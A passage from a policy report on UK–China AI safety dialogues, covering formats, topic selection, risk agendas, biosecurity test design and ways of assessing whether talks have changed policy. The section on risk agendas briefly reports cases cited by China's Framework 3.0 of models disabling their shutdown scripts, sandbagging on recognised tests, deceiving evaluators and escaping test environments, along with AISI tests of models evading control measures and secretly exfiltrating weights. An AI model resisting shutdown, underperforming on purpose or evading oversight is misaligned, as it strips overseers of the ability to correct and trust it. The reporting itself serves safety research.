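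A 2026 speech by Xi Jinping focused attention on the risk of losing control of AI. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that China's leaders meant the same thing by the term as foreign safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. British participants who hear Chinese speakers endorse "human control" should therefore ask them what they would count as a loss of control.

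The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and for global emergency response mechanisms. Similar points appeared in the London IDAIS statement three months earlier. A chair's statement usually represents only the chair's views, so British attendance would not have meant British agreement.

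British attendance in 2025 and 2026 is mostly unconfirmed. Ambassador Zheng invited Britain to send a senior delegation in 2025, but the invitation doesn't show that one went. Trager was in Shanghai for the IDAIS meeting, which ended the day before the conference opened, and he may have stayed for it. An organiser who wants to attend the next conference alongside British participants could ask the Foreign Office and Concordia AI early who is going.

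### The formats compared

IDAIS suits scientists who want to endorse a proposal, while Singapore or the report is more useful to people with test results to compare.

| Format | Participants | Confidentiality | Output | British role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Senior scientists and governance experts, some company staff; officials usually meet them separately | Statements public, with signatories; discussions unpublished | Five joint statements, 2023–2026 | Venue for two meetings; Oxford co-hosted one; one to four British-based signatories on each of the first four lists |
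| China–Europe Track II | Experts from think tanks, international bodies, companies and universities | Names and countries unpublished | Summary of findings, April 2026 | Unknown |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, plus an advisory panel of nominees | Names and text public | Two editions and an interim update between them | Government commissioned it; secretariat in AISI |
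| Singapore exchanges | Mostly researchers, some company staff | Participants and results public | Shared research priorities | Researchers from Oxford and Faculty AI in 2025 |
| World AI Conference safety forums | Chinese officials, scholars and companies, with foreign speakers | Speeches mostly public; private meetings alongside | Speeches, recordings and, in 2026, a chair's statement for the whole conference | Trager spoke in 2024; attendance at the 2025 and 2026 forums unconfirmed |

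## Choosing topics both sides can discuss

A topic suits a UK–China dialogue if both countries want the problem solved, experts can discuss it without giving away secrets, it is technical enough for them to learn something, and somebody can act on the result. Most research on choosing topics concerns the United States and China, so organisers have to check whether its results apply to the UK.

### Four tests

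A Cold War case passes all four tests. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* to show why rivals sometimes help each other. Both governments wanted to prevent accidental escalation, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the designs gave Soviet engineers something to build.

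An organiser can test whether both sides share an interest in a topic by asking each host what harm in its own country the discussion might help prevent. If a host can only name a harm to the other side, or a concession it hopes to win, the interest isn't shared.

Sensitivity is harder to judge because experts can leak two kinds of information. In its brief on track two topics, IAPS calls the first "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with more dangerous abilities. The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals how capable a country's systems are when its government would have preferred to keep that secret. A scientist can do this by accident, for example by mentioning which research areas an employer is investing in.

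Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so explaining them in detail can help a rival. IAPS gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. It considers other topics less risky, including lessons from auditing models, experience with national regulation, and ways to detect abnormal behaviour in a system.

Technical content gives the participants claims they can check. If two delegations discuss how to test a model that performs badly on purpose, they will soon find out whether they understand each other, whereas they can agree about "responsible AI" without finding out. For follow-up, the organiser should be able to name a body that could use the result, such as a standards committee with a draft open for comment.

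A topic that fails one test can often pass if it is narrowed. "AI and cyberattacks" is too sensitive for most groups, but they could probably discuss what a developer should report when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment.

### Common ground in American and Chinese documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared interests in documents that Chinese and American organisations wrote for domestic readers. The two lead authors worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and the University of Oxford. In April 2024 the team collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations, in which governments address foreign audiences.

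Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they covered. This produced 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then separately graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant most of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

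| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
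| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on ordinary product quality, but a new dialogue would add more on other topics. Siddiqui and colleagues warned that talks are not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground.

The moderate category contains the more interesting subjects, but some of the agreement there is superficial. Both countries had a form of registration, but the American one applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the Chinese one to services able to influence public opinion. Both countries' documents also mention outside audits, but American ones tend to treat an independent check as desirable in itself, while Chinese ones treat it as an option for a company that lacks the staff to do its own.

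The team then matched topics to four kinds of talks:

- **Official talks** would cover national security: which dangerous abilities to test for, where to set critical thresholds, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors.
- **Standards bodies**, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would take reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products.
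- **Industry groups** would work on tracing and labelling AI-generated content. The study suggests that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an association of leading companies, either admit Chinese firms or open a separate dialogue with them.
- **Track two talks** would take newer ideas. Lawyers could compare thresholds for computing power and systems for registering models, while scientists at meetings such as IDAIS could discuss using AI to test other AI.

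These assignments are sensible, but the evidence behind them is dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Of the 16 company documents, 13 are Chinese and only three are American. The researchers also didn't formally measure how consistently they had labelled the passages. A British organiser can use the results as a list of candidate topics, and could repeat the method on a dozen current British and Chinese documents in a few weeks.

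### Technical work that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues started by considering the dangers of working together. Their paper has 22 authors, including Siddiqui, Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, so it isn't independent of IDAIS or of the document study. It distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. The British and American AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together.

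The authors assessed each area of research against four risks:

1. The work might make AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It might help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It might expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It might give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

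The paper rates two of its four areas as less challenging. One is verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. A verifier checks a claim the developer has already made, so the work needn't reveal new abilities. It still carries some risk, because an inspector counting the chips in a data centre might also notice its security systems. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

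The other area is shared protocols, which record good practice that both sides already know, so discussing them transfers little new knowledge. One example is an agreed definition of an "AI incident", which would let each country run its own reporting system and still compare the results. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

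Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. A shared computing cluster could be used to train a harmful model as easily as a safe one. Joint tests may require access to the model and to the partner's testing systems, and either partner could compromise them. Developers could also use the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance to improve a product.

The authors didn't want rivals to avoid these two areas altogether. Sharing software for organising tests, such as AISI's Inspect, probably reveals no national secrets. Research on whether tests are reliable, such as how to tell if a model has already seen the questions in its training data, is also fairly safe.

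The paper assesses the risks of cooperation in each area but doesn't compare the benefits, and a low-risk topic can still be slow to produce results. It describes methods for verifying the use of computing power as being at an early stage in 2025, so verification suits a group of researchers who expect to meet for several years. A group that needs a result within months would do better to work on incident definitions.

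### What former negotiators expected

In Kimmel's poll, published in September 2026, the former negotiators and the track two participants rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former negotiators rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. The first was nuclear risk. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which companies and governments everywhere depend on. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the second topic, but that the work would need close cooperation.

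When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four areas led:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel explained the success of the first three by saying that experts can discuss them technically and that the two governments' interests generally align.

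Before quoting the poll, it is worth checking how many people sat on each panel and how their scores became percentages, because in a small group one or two pessimists could move a topic across the 50% line. The feasibility scores also concern official US–China talks, so a low score isn't a reason to drop a topic from track two. Unofficial experts may be more useful on a subject that officials can't yet handle.

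Nuclear risk is poorly suited to talks between Britain and China, because the negotiators were judging a subject on which the US and Chinese presidents had already reached an agreement that did not include Britain. Non-state actors would suit them much better as a topic. They also appear in the document study's proposals for official talks, and Poe Zhao, the analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, named them among the most practical starting points for the new US–China dialogue, along with uncontrollable AI agents and the notification of incidents. Britain shares the interest in all three, and none of them requires it to match the United States or China in building models.

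### British and Chinese risk agendas

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research agenda is the best public guide to the frontier risks that British testers study. The science department released it on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research with both helpful and harmful uses), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

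The closest Chinese document to AISI's agenda is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked on it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It covers a much wider range of topics than AISI's agenda, from faulty training data to accidents with robots.

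| Subject | AISI's research agenda | Framework 3.0 | Use in a UK–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether models can get around the measures meant to control them; a benchmark of 50 tasks on self-replication | Models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, resist shutdown or break out of test environments; AI that improves itself | Good, if limited to test methods and public cases |
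| Cyberattacks | More than 80 automated tests; research on giving defenders an advantage | Easier attacks, defences that fall behind, agents that attack on their own initiative | Good for incident reports and repairs; poor for specific weaknesses |
| Influence on people | Manipulation, persuasion and deception | "Cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideology, according to OhmyNews | Poor, because it soon leads to censorship |
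| Robots | Not one of the six areas | Errors of perception, physical injury, emotional dependence, failures in groups of machines | Possible, but with other British experts |
| Supply chains | Not one of the six areas | Foreign export controls, listed as a risk | Leave to trade officials |

The two sides' concerns overlap most on loss of control. TC260 cites reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately scored badly after recognising a test. It also mentions models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems outside it. The framework's preface says that AI is starting to show signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun human foresight and control. AISI's researchers work on closely related questions, and one of their tests checks whether a model can secretly copy out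 another model's weights while completing a legitimate task.

These concerns are not new in China. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous version of the framework. In Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

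The framework is guidance, so developers don't have to change anything if Chinese experts endorse a passage from it at a meeting. Discussing other Chinese texts may lead to more practical follow-up. Outlook India reports that work has begun on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, and TC260 opened a public consultation on a guide to developing them securely on 18 September 2026. A dialogue on agents could aim to produce joint technical comments on drafts like these.

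On the British side, AISI may not be able to share what it knows. Its agenda puts the British government, the American government and national security partners first among the recipients of its findings, although it also mentions contact with many other governments. AISI's and Chinese testers' networks do overlap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 consensus document names Kat Lyness of AISI, Hu Naying of CAICT and several staff of the Shanghai AI Laboratory in one list. This suggests that they could easily be introduced, though it doesn't establish that they worked together.

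### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", usually protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security", usually protection from enemies. The cover of Framework 3.0 uses both translations, with "safety" in the English title and "security" (as part of "cybersecurity") in the English name of the committee that published it.

English translations of different versions of the same document can also differ. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* refers in English to "safety and security risks", whereas the corresponding headings in version 3.0 use only "safety risks". A reader of the English might conclude that the committee was no longer concerned with security, although the Chinese titles of both versions use *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Translation into Chinese can also hide a change in British terms. When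 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, English speakers could see that its priorities had shifted, but an ordinary Chinese translation of its name would be the same before and after.

If the two sides agree to "strengthen cooperation on AI safety", the British participants may have in mind tests for dangerous abilities. A Chinese official who reads *anquan* in the Chinese version could reasonably include everything in Framework 3.0, whose section on supply-chain *anquan* includes a complaint that some countries use export controls to cut off chips and software. On that reading, Britain would have agreed to discuss its own trade restrictions. The framework's wider concerns could enter the discussion in the same way. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that an appendix to the framework lists respect for national sovereignty among the principles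 of trustworthy AI.

The disagreement would surface later, when one side proposed a project that the other didn't recognise as part of the agreement, even though neither had lied or mistranslated anything.

The remedy is to name the harm, who might cause it and what the two sides will do. For example, "Both sides will compare methods for testing whether a model helps unauthorised people make biological weapons" avoids the word *anquan*. If the word has to stay, the text can list what it covers. Asking each delegation what the sentence excludes also helps, because people often agree on the central cases but disagree about borderline ones.

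### A worked example: tests for help with biological weapons

A session on biological weapons easily meets the criteria of shared interest and technical content. The topic is sensitive, however, because a good test of whether a model gives dangerous help may itself contain dangerous information. AISI includes dual-use science among its six areas but publishes no details of that work in its agenda.

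The two sides should first discuss what their terms mean, because they may not be testing for the same thing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents focused on how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet. CAICT's early benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A model could pass a test for forbidden content and fail one for added capability if it refused every question that named a weapon but helped with each harmless-looking step. It could also fail the first and pass the second by repeating a frightening textbook paragraph that gives no practical help. CAICT later renamed its categories, so the British side should ask how Chinese testers now classify biological risks.

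British and Chinese experts could also discuss how to design the test without naming any pathogen. AISI describes a design that could be applied to biology in its plans for research on criminal misuse. Some participants would work on a long task with an AI system, others would use only an internet search, and graders would score both groups against criteria written by specialists. The experts could compare views on how many people such a study needs, how much training those people should have, and whether success at a harmless laboratory task predicts success at a dangerous one.

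Both sides can also share general results, because some are already public. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a chart that compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. The chart shows the general trend without including the protocols.

| Can share | Share only after clearance | Keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of "help", "novice" and "expert" | Results for a named model that are not yet public | Test questions, model answers and marking criteria that contain dangerous detail |
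| The outline of a study: groups, comparison, size, rules for stopping | Examples based on harmless organisms | Names of agents with methods for making, improving or releasing them |
| Published results and general trends | The amount of expert time a test needs | Access to unreleased models or their weights |
| Types of safeguard, such as refusals or screening of users | Lessons from a safeguard that failed and that the developer has repaired | Working ways around a safeguard, or techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities |

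The items in the last column are dangerous for different reasons. Detailed questions could teach a reader something about making a weapon. They could also help someone train a model to be good at weapon-making by letting them measure its progress, a danger that Bucknall and colleagues raise about evaluations in general. A working way around a safeguard is a vulnerability, which the finder should report privately to the developer. Access to an unreleased model might reveal how advanced it is, even if nobody intends to copy it.

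One follow-up would avoid most of these problems. Both sides could separately test the same open-weight model, which each can download without asking the other for access, using their own private questions. They would agree beforehand on a one-page form for reporting the kind of participants, the comparison group and a broad result such as "no clear help" or "some help". Even these forms should go through clearance before they are exchanged, because a result of "some help" would point bad actors towards a useful model. If the results differed, the two sides could check whether their test designs explained the difference before arguing about the model.

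Nobody has reported a UK–China exercise of this kind. University biosecurity specialists could run the first session in a track two meeting, and AISI and CAICT could receive a summary.

### Subjects that usually stay off the agenda

Chips, the copying of models, censorship and military use matter to one or both governments. They usually stay off the agenda because the people at an AI safety meeting can't settle them, and arguing about them can use up the time.

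Decisions about chip exports belong to trade and security officials. Kimmel recommended leaving export controls in the economic channels where Washington and Beijing already discuss them. That will be harder to arrange with Chinese participants who regard the controls themselves as an AI risk, which is how Framework 3.0 classifies them. A British host who calls the subject irrelevant rejects part of the Chinese definition of AI risk. It is better for the hosts to agree beforehand that the meeting won't cover supply chains, and to name the officials who handle them.

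Copying a model usually means distillation, in which a developer uses the model's outputs to help train another. Critics in the United States accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models without permission. The subject involves both commercial rights and national rivalry, and British participants can do little to resolve a dispute between American and Chinese companies. Discussing how to detect distillation would also mean discussing the companies' defences. A session on protecting model weights from criminals is a workable substitute, since Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about weight theft in both countries' documents.

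Kimmel expected that the United States and China would never agree on censorship, and Britain is unlikely to reach agreement with China either. Censorship can still come up when the two sides discuss testing, because a Chinese evaluation may cover both politically sensitive content and physical dangers. The organiser should therefore choose individual risks from a Chinese test to discuss, rather than the whole test.

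Discussing military uses of AI requires different participants, because scientists from universities and companies may not know what their armed forces are doing or may not be allowed to discuss it. Zhao thought that the US–China dialogue might later take up AI in nuclear command and other high-risk military settings, but noted that these were experts' ideas and not agreed government positions. The China–Europe meetings run by Tsinghua's CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue show that unofficial experts can discuss military AI in a dedicated series. If a participant raises the subject at a civilian meeting, the chair can offer to pass the question to that series.

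## Judging whether a dialogue has changed anything

Most of what is known about UK–China talks comes from their hosts, who usually report that the meetings went well. An assessor can avoid reading too much into these reports by separating four levels of result: the hosts held a meeting, the participants published an output, somebody's understanding changed, and a government or company changed what it does. Success at one level doesn't imply success at the next, and levels can be skipped, since a private conversation could change a policy without leading to any publication.

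### The evidence each level needs

A dated notice from each host is enough to establish that a meeting took place. A long series of meetings shows that the hosts wanted to continue and could pay for it, but it isn't evidence that the dialogue affected policy. For example, Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of their US–China dialogue by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

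Assessing an output requires its text, its date and the names of the people who produced it. After the eighth meeting of the US–China track two dialogue on the digital economy, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published a consensus text that included the date and names. But a group can easily publish a text that repeats what both governments already say, so it helps to compare the output with what the participants had written before they met. A proposal that none of them had made before is more likely to have come from the dialogue.

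A change in understanding is harder to show. Most people who have travelled to a two-day meeting will say they learned something, so a better survey asks everyone the same questions a few weeks before the meeting and again some months afterwards. For instance, British and Chinese participants could each rate the danger of open-weight models and predict how the other side will rate it. If the predictions move closer to the real ratings, the two sides understand each other better, even if nobody has changed their mind.

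People who accepted an invitation but couldn't attend make a useful comparison group. If their predictions improve as much as the participants' do, the news or a published paper probably explains the change. A survey of about twenty participants can detect only large shifts, and the organiser should publish totals that don't identify anyone. No UK–China dialogue is known to have published such a survey.

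The existing evidence on whether dialogues build understanding is testimony from US–China talks. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the group "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, said at a public event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among its experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Her admission makes the rest of her account more believable, though it still concerns the experts who took part and not their governments.

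For a policy effect, the assessor has to identify a change and then show that it would not have happened, or not then, without the dialogue. Four kinds of evidence can help:

- **Shared wording** is the cheapest to find. If a phrase from a dialogue's statement turns up in a later regulation, the drafters may have read the statement, or both groups may have taken the phrase from somewhere else.
- **Drafting histories** show when a phrase entered a text and sometimes who proposed it.
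- **Officials' testimony** can explain why a government acted. It is worth most when the official took part in the decision, had no stake in the dialogue and can name the proposal that made a difference.
- **A comparison with what would have happened anyway** draws on earlier plans and on similar decisions that no dialogue preceded.

Track two talks are especially hard to assess in this way because they give governments "total deniability", as David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua group told Brookings. A minister who wants deniability is unlikely to leave a record showing that an idea came from a think tank.

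### What research outside AI has established

There are few formal evaluations of track two diplomacy, and Rani explains why in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to hold dialogues, and comparing countries that talk with countries that don't raises the problem of endogeneity. When relations improve, governments become more willing both to let their experts meet and to sign agreements, so dialogues and agreements can occur together without one causing the other.

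An earlier review by Stephen Clare for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found one statistical study linking track two talks to better results in negotiations. Clare gave it little weight, partly because it was not an experiment and might not have measured what it claimed to. Researchers also have no agreed definition of track two diplomacy. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* warns that they end up studying different things under the same name, and that sceptics can attack the field by citing unrepresentative cases. Supporters can also cite unrepresentative cases, most often Pugwash.

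The Pugwash case concerns the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Each could protect only two sites, and later only one. American scientists had come to think that such defences were dangerous because a country facing them would build more warheads to overwhelm them. They also thought that in a crisis both sides would be tempted to strike first, because the attacker's defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

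According to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book is Rani's main source, the Americans persuaded influential Soviet scientists at Pugwash and related meetings. Those scientists then persuaded their leaders, who agreed to limits. Rani checked each step and found that the evidence gets weaker from one step to the next.

There is good evidence that the Soviet scientists were persuaded. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument, but later that year, after more informal meetings, he was sympathetic to it. Two Americans who had met him both before and after credited those meetings with the change. It is less certain that the Soviet scientists needed Pugwash to change their minds. Some Soviet citizens who never attended came to oppose missile defences on their own, partly by reading American arguments, although Evangelista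 thought these people were unusually independent.

The scientists also had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and other senior politicians, but there is very little evidence that they appealed to them directly. Soviet leaders did begin to use the American reasoning, in public and in private. Rani was cautious about this because the leaders may have adopted the language simply to show that they were ready to negotiate. A British phrase in a Chinese text, or the reverse, could have the same explanation.

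Rani then asked whether the leaders would have agreed to limits without the scientists' warnings, and judged two explanations to be about equally likely. The leaders may already have concluded that missile defence didn't work, in which case they lost little by giving it up and the warnings were unnecessary. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, in which case the warnings were crucial.

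| Claim about track two talks | Rani's grade for the Pugwash case |
|---|---|
| They produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence: the Americans brought the idea with them |
| They change participants' policy preferences | Strong |
| Those preferences would not have changed otherwise | Weak |
| Participants change government policy by passing on ideas | Weak |
| They share information and build relationships | None for information; strong for relationships among the scientists |
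| They advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak |

Even so, Rani called the case a "proof of concept" that track two diplomacy can have very large effects. One reader questioned how this fitted with the weak grades, since the study also described leaders as already strongly inclined towards the policy. Rani told another reader that Pugwash had not been strictly necessary for the treaty, because the Soviets might have accepted an American proposal during the negotiations, though Rani thought this unlikely.

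Other historians differ on how much credit to give. *Communicators in the Cold War* treats Pugwash and a smaller Soviet–American group, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, as a political success that helped bring the Soviet Union round to the American scientists' approach to arms control. Kraft (2018) distinguishes direct influence on policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion. Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. Kraft's evidence includes general praise from senior politicians such as Henry Kissinger, which shows that they valued the conferences but not that the conferences changed any particular decision.

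A reader writing a doctorate on arms control objected more broadly that researchers can't use a case chosen for its success to estimate how often such efforts succeed. Rani accepted that the study revealed little about typical dialogues and defended it as a way to find out how much the best ones can achieve. That is worth knowing if a few great successes account for most of the value of track two diplomacy. But someone judging a particular UK–China dialogue also needs to know what a typical dialogue achieves, which the Pugwash case can't show.

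The Soviet case suggests what to look for. The Soviet scientists had very good access to their leaders, the two groups met often enough to trust each other, and the leaders had their own reasons to want an agreement at the time. Evangelista's evidence suggests that contact outside the main conferences was crucial. A dialogue that meets once every ten months, with no contact in between, would lack one of these conditions.

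### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The strongest claim that an AI dialogue has changed anything concerns the United States and China. In November 2024, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of track two talks between Brookings and Tsinghua with laying the groundwork for this agreement.

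Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, was more careful at the event in January 2025. He said that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and that the two presidents had since endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and traced the progress to the group's glossary. The host, the delegation leader and the funder all benefit if people believe the talks influenced the presidents' statement, but the connection is plausible. The talks began in October 2019, long before the statement, and Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so the American side had a way to reach the people who prepared it.

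Other accounts credit the governments' own talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 "produced" the agreement later that year. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, also goes from the Geneva meeting to the nuclear statement, and calls track two "an important supplementary channel". Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the unofficial talks, so he had good reason to mention their contribution if he thought it decisive.

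The idea was also circulating a year before the statement. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) discussed a Hong Kong newspaper's report, published before Biden and Xi met that November, of a possible ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. The unofficial dialogue was four years old by then, so it could have helped put the subject on the agenda, but so could many officials and scholars who had never attended it. Officials could also have thought of the idea themselves, since Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, called human control a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

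On this evidence, the track two talks probably made some American officials more confident that Chinese experts would accept the principle. Nobody has shown that the statement would have failed or come later without the talks. An internal American or Chinese paper that recommended the wording and cited the dialogue could show this, as could testimony from an official who drafted the statement but took no part in the talks.

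The size of the effect also matters. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement, and Sullivan said it didn't arise from any fear that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons. Even if the dialogue gets full credit for its part, it would have helped to produce a public assurance about something neither government was planning to do.

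### From scientists' statements to Chinese policy

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, makes the wider claim that unofficial initiatives such as the first two IDAIS meetings produced statements that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The report doesn't name a negotiation, and for this claim it cites only the study of promising US–China topics by Siddiqui and colleagues.

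That study can't support the claim, because it used domestic documents to suggest topics for future dialogues and didn't examine how any negotiation went. Unofficial talks may still have informed official ones somewhere, but an organiser who quotes the ITU in a funding application would be relying on a UN agency's authority for a claim the agency didn't substantiate.

IDAIS may have had a more specific influence on CnAISDA, the network of Chinese AI institutions. CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to ...", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. These thresholds resemble the red lines in the IDAIS statements. The network's leaders include Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who signed the first IDAIS statement, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who signed later ones.

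This shows that IDAIS ideas could easily have reached the document, but not that the ideas in it came from IDAIS, because some of these people held similar views before it existed. MIRI records that Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments in March 2023, and a statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that May. In July, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The first IDAIS meeting took place in October. Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control therefore continued a concern that Chinese officials had expressed before IDAIS began.

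The same caution applies to TC260's Framework 3.0. It shares several concerns with the IDAIS red lines, but the committee's experts could have learned of these concerns from published research. TC260's public consultations offer a better test. If an IDAIS participant submitted a comment on a draft and the committee changed the text to match, anyone could check the change by comparing the two versions.

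The evidence is clearer for the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it in a May 2026 essay on relations with the United States to argue that AI was advancing fast and had become a global problem. A citation is better evidence than similar wording because it names the source. This one shows that the report reached people who advise on Chinese foreign policy, though they may have cited it to support a view they already held.

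### The Seoul commitments

The best example of shared wording is a set of voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul. Britain and South Korea announced the agreement in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework showing how it would meet the commitments (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign up.

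That December an industry alliance under CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released its own commitments, with 17 Chinese signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities in language with the Seoul commitments. Signatories to both promise red-teaming for severe threats, openness about what models can and can't do, and internal structures for keeping frontier systems secure. The overlap is specific and the Chinese text appeared seven months later, so its drafters very probably used the Seoul commitments as a model. This is the closest recorded case of a British initiative changing what Chinese AI companies say, but it is evidence of the summit's influence, not that of a UK–China dialogue or IDAIS.

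Any case that IDAIS changed company behaviour would have to rest on Zhipu. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement on red lines two months before Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments. But people from ByteDance and RealAI also signed the statement, and neither company joined the commitments. One company out of three is weak evidence. It would help to know which Chinese companies the British and Korean governments invited, because an invitation may be a better explanation for Zhipu's decision to join than a scientists' meeting.

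AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. At the Shanghai conference that July, CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version of the Chinese commitments, with a little more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories. The British initiative had thus changed the wording of Chinese companies' promises but had not yet got its own Chinese signatories to keep theirs.

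The finding is more than a year old and needs a fresh check before anyone quotes it as the position in late 2026. The check should start from the UK government's current list, because the government had added more organisations by February 2025. The assessor can then look on each Chinese company's website, in Chinese as well as English, for a dated safety framework that deals with severe risks, without counting promises to publish one soon.

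Britain has also influenced Chinese practice without needing a dialogue. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, AISI's testing software, for an analysis of frontier risks that it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. Anyone can download Inspect, so its use in Shanghai can't count as a result of UK–China talks unless somebody shows that a meeting led the laboratory to adopt it.

### A worked example: the think tanks and the Cyber Dialogue

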